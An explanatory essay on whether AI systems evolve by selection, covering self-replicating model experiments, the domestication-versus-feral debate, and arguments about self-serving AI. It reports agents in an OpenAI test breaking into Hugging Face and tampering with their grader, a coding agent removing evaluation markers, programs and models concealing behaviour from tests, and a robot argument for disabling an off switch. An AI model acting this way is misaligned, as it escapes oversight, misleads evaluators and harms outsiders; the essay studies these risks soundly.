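| Teaches a new model from its own output | The genome and part of its knowledge | Errors in writing out the genome | Copies the genome well and the knowledge poorly |
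| Copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy | The weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

Other researchers had already shown the first, including Pan and colleagues in their Fudan experiments.

In the second method, the genome is a short program that builds and trains a new model. The model learns to reproduce the program's text, which it writes one character at a time, and its occasional errors are the mutations. Hintze ran everything in a sealed environment that supplied the computing but did not select or correct offspring genomes.

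The first ancestor had about 1.2 million parameters and a 1,791-character genome written by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5. Hintze followed it for three generations, taking 20 offspring from each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. Every mutation in the rest was fatal, since almost any change to working code breaks it. To find out whether mutations could be inherited, Hintze added passages that the computer copies but never runs. One model then acquired a harmless misspelling in one of these passages. All 20 of its offspring carried the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

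To test selection next, Hintze deliberately designed a poor replicator, with exact copies making up only about 5.5 percent of its offspring, and started a population of 100. Each model had the same compute budget, so models that took less compute to train could produce more offspring. In the first few generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 could reproduce. After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and all 88 models able to reproduce at the end had inherited both.

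These results satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions, and the improvement came from the models' own copying errors. The outcome depends heavily on how success is defined. In an earlier trial, Hintze chose parents by how little training they required, and a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

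Hintze also gave the genomes other content and followed single lineages for longer. One carried a simple controller for a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. At each step, the best-scoring offspring that could reproduce became the next parent. The controller started at about chance and played perfectly after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one GPU. This lineage had an advantage over the others because its genome actively varied the controller while copying the rest more accurately.

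Parts of the genome that were not under selection decayed. Another lineage's genome carried 100 facts that had no effect on reproduction, and after 300 steps, 26 contained errors. A third lineage, selected for cheap and accurate copying, cut the cost of a copy more than 20,000-fold, while a short story in its genome lost words and much of its meaning. By analogy, an AI lineage selected only for spreading might gradually lose the good behaviour its makers had built in, even without selection against that behaviour.

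All these models were tiny and could do almost nothing else. Hintze still warns that someone could evolve a small replicator to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. Writing the first genome takes a capable model, but several can do it. Five of nine flagship models produced a genome whose offspring reproduced in turn, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models running on local hardware did.

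### Why exact copying takes over

Retraining a model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried copying the weights directly, with small random changes. The weights were now the genome, and they produced the program that did the copying. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, again with the block-catching game. Models that could reproduce began with 50 percent of trials correct and improved on average only to between 57 and 60 percent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them.

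Twelve populations survived the highest mutation rate because they stopped mutating. In each, a mutation independently disabled the instruction that altered the weights, so every later copy was exact. Exact copiers spread because all their copies work, while mutation breaks some of an ordinary model's copies. If it breaks a tenth of them and everything else is equal, exact copiers that start as 1 percent of the population make up about two-thirds of it after 50 generations and more than 99 percent after 100.

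Once exact copies have taken over, selection has removed the variation it acts on, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the population cannot adapt. Biologists find that selection also tends to lower mutation rates in organisms, but those rates never reach zero because organisms cannot copy themselves perfectly, as software can. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent the takeover, all 80 populations in that trial died out.

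This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems that copy their own weights would keep evolving by random mutation. But the game never changed, so staying adaptable brought little benefit. If hosts were searching for a particular trace and deleting every copy that had it, a lineage that still varied might outlast those that copied themselves exactly. A population can also keep growing after it stops evolving, as knotweed does.

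### When a real model teaches its offspring

Hintze ran a test with a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters. A genome cannot hold everything such a model has learned, so the offspring had to learn from its parent. The parent generated a large body of text, and the offspring, a new network starting from random weights, learned both to match the parent's predictions and to write out the genome.

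The child learned the genome much faster than it gained general ability. After about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, most of the genomes it wrote worked, and many were exact. After two billion, its lead over random guessing on seven standard tests was still only about a third of its parent's. That share might level off at about 41 percent with more training, but a straight line with no plateau fits the measurements equally well.

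The child best retained the facts for which its parent's confidence was highest, and did worst on text unlike what the parent usually wrote. Hintze measured the losses for only one generation but expects each further generation to lose more. If every generation kept a third of its parent's lead, great-grandchildren would have about 4 percent of the original model's lead.

Training a child on two billion tokens took about two days on a rented data-centre GPU and cost $100 to $200, or took three days on a high-end gaming card. The original model had trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many. Training a better child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days. A single generation of 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one gaming card, and evolution needs many generations. Large companies could afford far more hardware, but they would have little reason to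 make worse copies slowly when they can copy the weights exactly in minutes.

This model also could not have started the process unaided. Hintze had to fine-tune it to produce the genome, because the smallest model that wrote one without fine-tuning had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many.

### Copying first, then fine-tuning

Copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy avoids both problems. The copy starts with everything its parent learned, and making it different takes only one short training run. A lineage could also pass on the fine-tuning texts, with changes. Researchers have built parts of this process, including models that generate their own fine-tuning data and populations of models whose weights are merged and mutated. Hintze did not test the full cycle and knew of no experiment in which a collection of training texts was inherited, varied and selected.

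Hintze calls this method Lamarckian self-modification and does not count it as Darwinian evolution. But Lewontin's conditions do not depend on how a difference arose. If fine-tuned copies differ, pass the difference on, and leave unequal numbers of descendants because of it, selection acts on them too.

The direction of the fine-tuning may matter more than the selection. Suppose every copy starts with a trait value of 0.50, and fine-tuning moves half of them up by 0.1 and half down by 0.1. If the higher ones are copied 1.5 times as often as the lower ones, selection raises the average by 0.02 per generation. If a system instead directs the fine-tuning to move every copy up by 0.1, the average rises five times as fast, and no variant has to die out. A lineage that could improve itself this way would change much faster than it would through natural selection alone.

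People already copy and fine-tune models on a huge scale, as the Hugging Face family trees show. They choose the parent model, supply the new data and decide whether to publish the result, so the traits that spread are largely the ones that suit them.

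## Finding out who controls reproduction

Dogs and wolves both evolve, but people decide which dogs have puppies. A dog that bites its owner will probably have none, while a wolf's reproduction depends on hunting and staying out of people's way. Models on Hugging Face are like dogs in this respect, because developers choose which ones to copy and fine-tune. A program that copied itself from one neglected server to another would be more like a stray that breeds on its own. Lewontin's three conditions could hold in either case, so they aren't enough to predict which traits will evolve.

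### More and less Darwinian populations

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Peter Godfrey-Smith treated natural selection as a matter of degree. His "Darwinian space" places each population on several scales. One scale measures how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another measures whether small changes have small effects on success or can ruin it, as almost any change ruined Hintze's copying programs. A third measures how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most wild animals and plants score high enough on all of these to be clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply without varying.

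*The Selfish Machine* places AI systems far from the clear cases of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from rivals, which tangles the lines of descent, and new versions often come from a large redesign instead of a small mutation. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents direct the process. People influence which variants appear and choose which ones to keep. Choosing which to keep matters more, because a breeder who picks the parents can steer a population even when the mutations are random.

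Boudry and Friederich use the distinction between breeding and blind selection to object to Hendrycks's argument that evolution will make AI selfish. Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that AI systems evolve, and those conditions cover both kinds of selection. But the claim that evolution usually produces selfish creatures is based on blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is fair when deciding whether a population evolves, but it is a mistake when predicting what the population will be like.

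### AI as a domesticated population

Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. By this standard, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided to build GPT-5 and release it; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models.

A breeder can stop a trait from spreading even when it would otherwise spread. Suppose one variant of an agent ignores some of its instructions and finishes more work, so customers copy it 1.2 times as often as the obedient variant. If the developer's tests catch and remove a quarter of the disobedient copies each round, that variant leaves only 0.9 copies for each one the obedient variant leaves, and it becomes less common. Catching one in six would cancel its advantage. Dog breeders have done something similar for centuries by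 killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of which ones it copies. Selecting AI systems to please people also has side effects. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that nothing in AI's development would produce a desire to dominate, and describes AI systems as selected to be submissive or sycophantic. It warns instead that a chatbot will confirm unrealistic beliefs and make some users more extreme.

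Breeders can also select for the wrong thing without noticing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the researchers made agents that score well on programming tests more likely to become parents. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes a descendant that got a perfect score on a different evaluation, meant to detect when agents falsely claimed to have used tools. The agent hadn't solved the problem but had removed the markers that the evaluation relied on.

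The paper also models this kind of mistake. Suppose the best behaviour is to choose one of two actions 60 percent of the time, but the developers' test rewards choosing it 55 percent of the time. Searching among more variants only brings a lineage to 55 percent sooner. Results outside the test can eventually correct the error, because a lineage that stays at 60 percent grows faster, but only by about 0.5 percent per generation. If that lineage starts as one in 10,000 of the population, it would typically need about 1,800 generations to reach half.

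### Breeding for milk and breeding for intelligence

In an April 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues make nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. Evolvable AI means AI systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the paper's "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control.

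Much existing work fits the breeder scenario, including programs that generate many prompts, test them and vary the best. The model for the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, the research program with competing pieces of code. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts how the code in Tierra evolved in ways nobody had asked for. Parasites emerged that saved effort by using other programs' copying instructions. Their hosts evolved resistance, and further parasites then exploited the first ones.

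Müller and colleagues think the breeder scenario is less safe than the comparison with farming suggests. Farmers can select cows for milk over thousands of years and keep control of the herd, because giving more milk doesn't make a cow better at escaping. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them or escape. A diagram from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research shows both kinds of breeding, one for traits unrelated to control and one for traits that may weaken it.

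In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that programs far better than any grandmaster are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, and that either someone has to program it or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

The chess example is good evidence against linking intelligence to a desire for power, but weaker evidence about ability. Unlike playing chess well, finding security flaws helps a program get into other computers, and developers now train and test AI systems for that skill. Lo and Zhao report that in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the intrusion. They also report that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with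 the system that graded them. As far as anyone knows, the agents had no evolved drive to dominate, but they still used the skill being tested to get around the test's limits. OpenAI kept control of their reproduction, however, because the weights stayed on its own hardware.

### Thousands of breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so a trait that the original developer selected against can return. A platform may prefer whatever keeps users engaged, and a criminal whatever gets past filters.

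Boudry answers that AI systems are still being bred even if many different people do the breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers, each with their own preferences, produced crop varieties without any central plan. He thinks this variety of preferences makes it less likely that AI systems will all evolve towards one selfish type, just as dogs have evolved in many directions. If criminals breed AI systems for attacks, the harm comes from what the criminals want, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from the companies that designed them to be addictive.

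Breeders do have different motives, but they can still select for the same traits. Someone who adapts a model to write crime fiction, someone who wants blunt medical answers and someone who writes malware may all remove the same refusals. When independent developers on Hugging Face changed licences, they tended to choose ones with fewer restrictions. A trait that hinders many breeders can disappear even if none of them wants a dangerous model and no model has escaped.

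### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral*, in which he argued that the scientists had overstated how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July 2026, and Boudry responded to their reply in *What Does AI Want?*

Müller and colleagues' main technical point is that testing can miss rare failures that will appear once a model is widely used. Developers increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour, because the internal workings are too complex to check. Biologists would call this selecting on the phenotype. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

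Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders worked this way for millennia before anyone knew about genes. Their methods sometimes failed, and he and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. But a breeder who discovers a poisonous potato can stop planting it. The precedent is much less reassuring for failures that prevent developers from withdrawing an AI system, such as an agent copying itself onto machines they can't reach.

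The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that deception in biology benefits the deceiver, as when a moth's false eyespots help it survive and leave offspring. He sees no such benefit for a language model, because fooling people doesn't affect a deployed model's future copies. He thinks models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, much as they can declare love in a romance. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, gives a system leverage over people, which the system could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate.

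Boudry's argument is hard to reconcile with his own account of domestication. He says developers retrain models that seem deceptive and select against deception in later releases. If so, passing the tests does affect how many copies a model leaves. Suppose the pushy variant behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so the developer catches only a tenth of its copies instead of a quarter. It now leaves 1.08 copies for each one the obedient variant leaves. Starting from 1 percent of the population, it would reach half in about 60 rounds, and it could do so without wanting anything.

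Stricter tests can favour concealment. If they catch 90 percent of openly pushy copies but only 10 percent of those that hide their pushiness, the ratio of hiders to open copies rises ninefold in each round. Lo and Zhao similarly find that strong penalties in their model can favour apparent compliance over real compliance. They cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which reasoning models, penalised for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

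But this kind of explanation needs many rounds, and the concealed trait has to survive each one. Boudry and Friederich point out that designers would have to miss the growing selfishness every time, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Sixty rounds is also far more major releases than any developer has made. If a model released in 2026 deceives its developer, training is a much more likely cause than accumulated selection. Selection could work faster, though, among agents that developers copy and modify every day.

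Müller and colleagues point to the self-copying experiments as a possible route to the ecosystem scenario when they discuss how soon the danger might arrive. In their April paper, they had asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild hosts for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison, and that they had meant people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated them better. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic.

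The age of a virus's lineage matters because a virus has to acquire its abilities by mutation or by borrowing genes from other viruses. AI systems can learn to break into computers during training, before any selection in the wild. They might also take what they need from public code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other species. AI's short history is therefore a good reason to doubt that selection in the wild has shaped it, but escaped systems could still be capable.

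The last disagreement is about the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues want governments to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that this ignores what people lose when they restrict a useful technology, citing opposition to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify an exception. The disagreement matters less here because he also endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, one of the measures the scientists want.

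Both sides think blind Darwinian evolution of AI would be dangerous, and neither thinks it is under way. Müller and colleagues grant that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, and they acknowledge in their April paper that people still maintain AI systems and that no known agent can fully replicate itself. Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, rather than the end of humanity.

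He bases part of that optimism on the observation that parasites rarely kill off their hosts. That generalisation is reasonable for parasites and hosts with a long shared history, but less reliable when the two have only recently come into contact, as with squirrelpox and Britain's red squirrels.

### How domesticated populations go feral

Biologists have studied many populations that escaped from human control. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) uses "feral" for free-living organisms that descend mainly from domesticated ancestors. They differ from domesticated organisms because people have stopped deliberately supporting their reproduction. Many live in farm fields and cities rather than in wilderness.

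Some feral populations start when domesticated organisms escape, and others when people release them deliberately, for example for hunting. Among 23 plants that have become feral weeds or invaders, about half descend from a single domesticated line, and the rest come from crosses with other domesticated lines or wild relatives. California's wild radish, a hybrid of the crop and a weed, has heavier fruit than either parent and has displaced both. But crosses between farmed and wild fish often do worse than the wild fish.

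Domestication makes some populations less able to survive without people. Crop plants often lose the ability to scatter their seeds, and maize depends on people to take its kernels off the cob and sow them. But Gering and colleagues suspect that other traits people selected, such as fast growth and high fertility, often help a feral population establish itself. A feral population inherits the effects of breeding and then adapts to new conditions, so they also reject the idea that it simply returns to its wild form.

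These cases suggest that a domesticated population is more likely to go feral if escapes and releases are frequent, if it can survive nearby without care, and if it can acquire useful traits from wild relatives. People have already released many open-weight AI models, which could run on idle or badly protected computers. AI has no wild relatives, but malware is a rough equivalent. Someone could combine a capable model with code that can already spread and hide, much as the radish gained traits from a weed. Traits that customers pay for, such as speed, low cost and persistence in long tasks, might also help AI go feral.

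Going feral should be harder for AI systems than it was for domesticated animals such as pigs and pigeons. A cow that wanders off can still graze and mate because domestication left it with a body that can do both. Most AI instances stop when someone stops paying for the server, so an escaped model has to find a way to keep itself running, which its predecessors never had.

Whether a feral AI population would stay docile is uncertain. A reader of Boudry's *Brooms* essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because people shaped their ancestors. Good behaviour in AI systems might persist in the same way, especially if copies are exact. But in Lo and Zhao's model, if people align AI systems by restricting them, that alignment gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people continue to reward it in some other way. Text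 in Hintze's genomes also decays when it is not under selection, which suggests that good behaviour could erode too.

### When the breeders compete

People have less control over which AI systems get reproduced when competition limits their choices. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective AI agents to beat their rivals, and to hand over more decisions to them in the process. A company that insists on docile agents may then lose to one that doesn't.

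Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But Boudry and Friederich recognise that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, so regulators will find it harder to anticipate how it can fail.

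How much customers push a company to be safe also depends on who its failures harm. Passengers have a strong reason to avoid a careless airline because they are on the plane. Hugging Face, however, wasn't a customer in the OpenAI test that led to the break-in. When a failure harms outsiders, customers may keep buying the product, so safety depends much more on regulation and on courts making the company pay.

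Lo and Zhao describe a related problem among the people who evaluate AI systems and support the helpful ones. Suppose 100 firms use AI agents. Careful vetting costs a firm $3 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm that would have been spread evenly over all 100 firms. If every firm vets its agents, each is $7 million better off. But a single firm that stops vetting saves $3 million and loses only $100,000. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection favours those who avoid the cost when everyone shares the benefit equally. Careful vetting can survive if those who do it gain something extra, but only when enough others are already taking part.

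*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, applies the argument to countries. It describes two hypothetical states run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's every need. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful. It might then take over its rival and eventually dispense with its own people.

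Suppose the two states start with equal output and equal populations. The generous one spends 30 percent of its output on its people and the other spends 10 percent. Each invests the rest at a return of 10 percent a year, so their economies grow by 7 and 9 percent. After 50 years, the less generous state's economy is about 2.5 times as large. If it keeps spending 10 percent on its people, they receive more than the generous state's people after about 60 years. Faster growth elsewhere doesn't by itself make anyone poorer. People lose out if the larger state conquers the smaller one or cuts its spending on people because they no longer produce anything.

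The result also depends on the assumption that people contribute nothing. If healthy and educated people raised the generous state's return on investment from 10 to 13 percent, it would grow by 9.1 percent, slightly faster than its rival. The author therefore advises people to stay economically relevant.

Domesticating AI would not solve this problem. Human rulers with perfectly obedient AI systems could face the same pressure to spend less on their people. Selection would then act on the rulers, favouring those who care less about everyone else.

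### Signs that control is changing hands

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask when a group of AI agents has become a lineage. They propose checking five properties:

- whether agents can create new instances by themselves
- whether changes to prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later agents
- whether anything produces new variants, such as fine-tuning or agents rewriting themselves
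- whether some variants do better than others, for example on benchmarks, in the market or by evading removal
- whether agents have access to browsers, cloud computing or other ways to act on the world

The list helps identify populations that could evolve, but it doesn't show who controls them. A developer could build a research system with all five properties and still choose every parent. The fourth property includes both success in the market and success at evading removal, so it doesn't distinguish selection by a breeder from selection in an ecosystem. Other observations would show more directly who controls reproduction.

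| What happens | If people control reproduction | If the environment does |
|---|---|---|
| A developer withdraws a version | Its instances stop | Copies keep running and replace those that people remove |
| The owner stops paying | The instances shut down | They obtain other hardware |
| Security teams delete copies | The remaining copies are no harder to find | The survivors are harder to find, and so are their offspring |
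| A variant becomes common | Customers or developers chose it | It spread among hosts who never chose it |

If one copy kept running after its owner stopped paying, that would show an escape but not a lasting loss of control. The strongest evidence of blind selection would be the pattern in the third row repeating over several rounds of deletion. Investigators would need to compare the copies before and after each round and check that the change was inherited, not made by a person updating the program.

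Open-weight models already fail part of the first test, because their developers can't recall them. But people still choose whether to run the copies, so control over reproduction has passed from the developer to many users.

Competition could take away a developer's freedom to choose even if all the copies of its model were on its own servers and it could switch them off at any time. None of these observations would reveal that loss. The evidence would have to come from whether the developer delays a release when a model fails a safety test, and whether it keeps to that delay after a rival launches a competing model.

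## Asking whether competition would make software self-serving

A rival's launch can push a developer to release a model that failed a safety test, but it doesn't explain how the model got its traits. A trait is self-serving if it helps an AI system keep running, spread or gain resources in ways that harm people. Selection could favour such traits if the systems that have them leave more copies. Training could reward them even in a model that is never copied. A system could also work out that staying switched on would help with whatever task it has, which is the argument from instrumental convergence. Control over copying would stop selection from favouring self-serving traits, but it would do little to stop them from arising through training or planning.

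### What selection rewards

Hendrycks calls an organism or an AI system selfish if its behaviour, intentional or not, increases the spread of its own information, often to the detriment of others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear among lions. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths.

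His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, as competition leads firms to give up control. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. People still choose which AI systems to copy, which counts against the first premise for now. The second is incomplete, because an AI system can also spread by being useful. An obedient assistant that customers copy a million times has spread its own information widely without necessarily making anyone worse off. Selection favours harmful behaviour only when that behaviour helps a system spread.

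Hendrycks describes some ways competition might make software self-serving. An AI system that merely appears useful can win customers, and one that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Suppose firms install equal numbers of two office agents that do the same work. Each year they remove 30 percent of the first type but only 10 percent of the second, because it is connected to payroll and email. After five years, 78 percent of the agents still running are of the second type. Banks have kept decades-old software for much the same reason. This is the most convincing part of Hendrycks's case, because the process can happen while people are fully in charge and takes only a few years. But it only gives us reason to expect software that is expensive to remove, which is very different from software that acts to prevent its removal.

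He also expects agents that follow the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to beat agents that never break it, because they have more options. That depends on enforcement. If breaking a law earns a firm an extra $10,000 a year and the chance of detection is 5 percent, breaking it pays only when the penalty is below $200,000. With larger penalties, selection favours the law-abiding agent.

Hendrycks sometimes bases his argument on planning instead of selection. He writes that many agents will preserve themselves because they have to keep functioning to achieve their goals. That could be true of a system with no ancestors or rivals, so the argument is not evidence about what selection favours.

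### Whether altruism would reach people

Natural selection does produce altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. Hendrycks goes through the mechanisms behind such cases and argues that none would protect people.

Kin selection is one way altruism can evolve. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely related they are. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more satisfies the rule, because *r* is one half for full sisters and half of three is more than one. (Hendrycks states the rule backwards, saying that the cost-benefit ratio must exceed relatedness, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) No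 benefit is large enough to satisfy the rule between people and AI systems, because their *r* is zero. Two copies of one model can have an *r* as high as 1, so Hendrycks expects AI systems to favour one another over people.

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule means similarity beyond the average for the competing population. If all the competitors run the same model, helping a copy makes no variant more common, so kin selection has no effect. When relatedness is zero, the rule predicts indifference, not hostility. Friendliness can also evolve without kinship. Dogs became friendly to people because people fed and bred the friendly ones.

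Reciprocity means helping others because they are likely to return the favour or because it earns a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks it would protect people only while they had something to offer, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. He makes a similar argument about group selection, in which cooperative groups outcompete others. He thinks groups of AI systems and people would lose to groups of AI systems alone, unless the people added something. Both arguments are sound if people contribute nothing, but that is far from true while people build the chips, run the power stations and own the machines.

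The remaining hope is that more intelligent systems would be more moral. Hendrycks points out that this would protect people only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, if those truths are good for people, and if AI systems act on them. Someone who gave each condition an independent 70 percent chance would be about 34 percent confident that all three hold. An AI system that set out to maximise total pleasure might decide to replace people with something that uses less space and energy.

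Hendrycks gives good reasons not to expect natural selection to make AI kind to people. How unkind it would make AI depends on what leads to a system being copied more, which researchers have studied directly in populations of small programs.

### Programs that competed for memory and processor time

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. He put it into Tierra, a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each program got slices of processor time, and copying sometimes introduced errors. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed programs, starting with the oldest and the most error-prone.

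The parasites that evolved to use their neighbours' copying code had only 45 instructions, so they took less time to copy. Some hosts not only resisted the parasites but captured their processor time when they ran the hosts' code. The hosts used that time to copy themselves, which drove the parasites out. These hosts' descendants came to rely on one another to reproduce, until cheats evolved that exploited this cooperation.

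Nobody had programmed this exploitation, but Ray's rules made it possible. Any program in Tierra could run another's code, though it couldn't overwrite it, whereas an ordinary operating system keeps programs out of one another's memory. Ray's rules also determined which size of program did best, because selection favoured long programs when they received more than their proportional share of processor time and short ones when long programs received less. The finding most likely to carry over to deployed AI is that a population will tend to exploit whatever its members leave open to one another. For AI agents, that could include shared code, shared memory files and services that don't check who is using them.

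Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and a colleague began in 1993, has different rules from Tierra. Each program has its own protected memory and gets extra processor time for solving logic problems. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest logic function they tested when simpler functions were also rewarded with processor time. When only the hardest function was rewarded, none of 50 populations evolved it. Helping people was not a goal of the programs in either system, but Avida's programs evolved to do useful work because that was how they got processor time.

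Avida also produced something very like deception, which Joel Lehman and colleagues describe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). To keep the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The population's copying rate levelled off for a while, then rose again. The programs had evolved to detect the test environment's inputs and stop copying when they received them, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population.

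These programs could not plan or understand anything. Concealment evolved because the test looked different from normal conditions and the population went through many generations. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, that form of concealment stopped working. Developers' safety tests could favour concealment in the same way, though only over many rounds.

Ray started with a working replicator, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with only random programs in *Computational Life* (2024). Their simulation held 131,072 of them, each 64 bytes long. In every round, it joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and split it again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and nothing rewarded copying. In about 40 percent of runs, self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over.

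The replicators were selfish in Hendrycks's sense because they spread by overwriting their neighbours, but they had no goals. Here too the result depended on the rules. The programming language had simple instructions for copying a byte from one place to another, and the researchers saw no replicators emerge in a different minimal language. The experiment shows that replication can start easily among tiny programs that can write on one another. It provides very little evidence about AI models, which take up many gigabytes and run on machines that stop programs from overwriting each other.

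### Staying on for the sake of the task

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would resist being switched off, because it can't win while it is off. It might also break into other computers, because more processing power would help it play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this pattern instrumental convergence.

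The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador took the opposite view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published by Scientific American in 2019. They argued that people tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Social animals evolved that drive because rank brought them food and mates. AI never had to survive in that way, so it has no survival instinct that could lead to a wish to take over. LeCun and Zador were more worried about how people might use AI, for example as a weapon.

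Stuart Russell, who named the gorilla problem, answered in an online debate that autumn. He described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. Suppose coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 5 percent chance that someone switches the robot off on the way. The robot can expect 0.95 points if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 point if it disables it. A robot that maximises its expected points will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no evolutionary history.

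LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would be foolish not to add safeguards to its objective. A penalty of 0.1 points for disabling the switch would be enough here, because disabling it would then bring an expected score of only 0.9 points. But if the chance of being switched off were 20 percent, leaving the switch alone would bring only 0.8 points, and the same penalty would fail. The penalty has to exceed the chance of being switched off multiplied by the value of the task, so tasks worth more points to the system need larger penalties.

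LeCun and Zador are right that nobody should expect AI to inherit an animal's drive to survive. Their argument doesn't cover a system that calculates it needs to stay on. LeCun addresses that case in his reply, which limits the danger mainly to systems with long or open-ended tasks.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of Omohundro's claim for idealised agents. Suppose an agent could end up in any of four situations, one of which is being switched off. If its goal were to reach one of the four, picked at random, it would do best by staying on in three cases out of four. With 100 possible situations, that rises to 99 cases out of 100. These fractions are not estimates of how often real models would resist shutdown, because real models' goals are not picked at random and real models are not perfect planners.

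Boudry thinks the debate confuses two meanings of the word "goal". An animal's goals are lasting drives that it has in every situation, tied to a sense of self and an urge to survive. A program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. A language model that receives no questions will stay idle indefinitely. Boudry cites Eric Drexler, who observes that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up on demand, do a brief task and stop, with no lasting entity that could have interests.

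This is a fair description of much commercial AI and a good reason not to assume that a model cares what happens to it next year. It is less reassuring about how a model behaves during a task. A reader of the essay replied that agents already pursue goals, if only for about an hour at a time, and that this length doubles roughly every seven months. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a target narrow enough to satisfy Boudry, a cybersecurity test, but they still took over other people's computers in pursuit of it.

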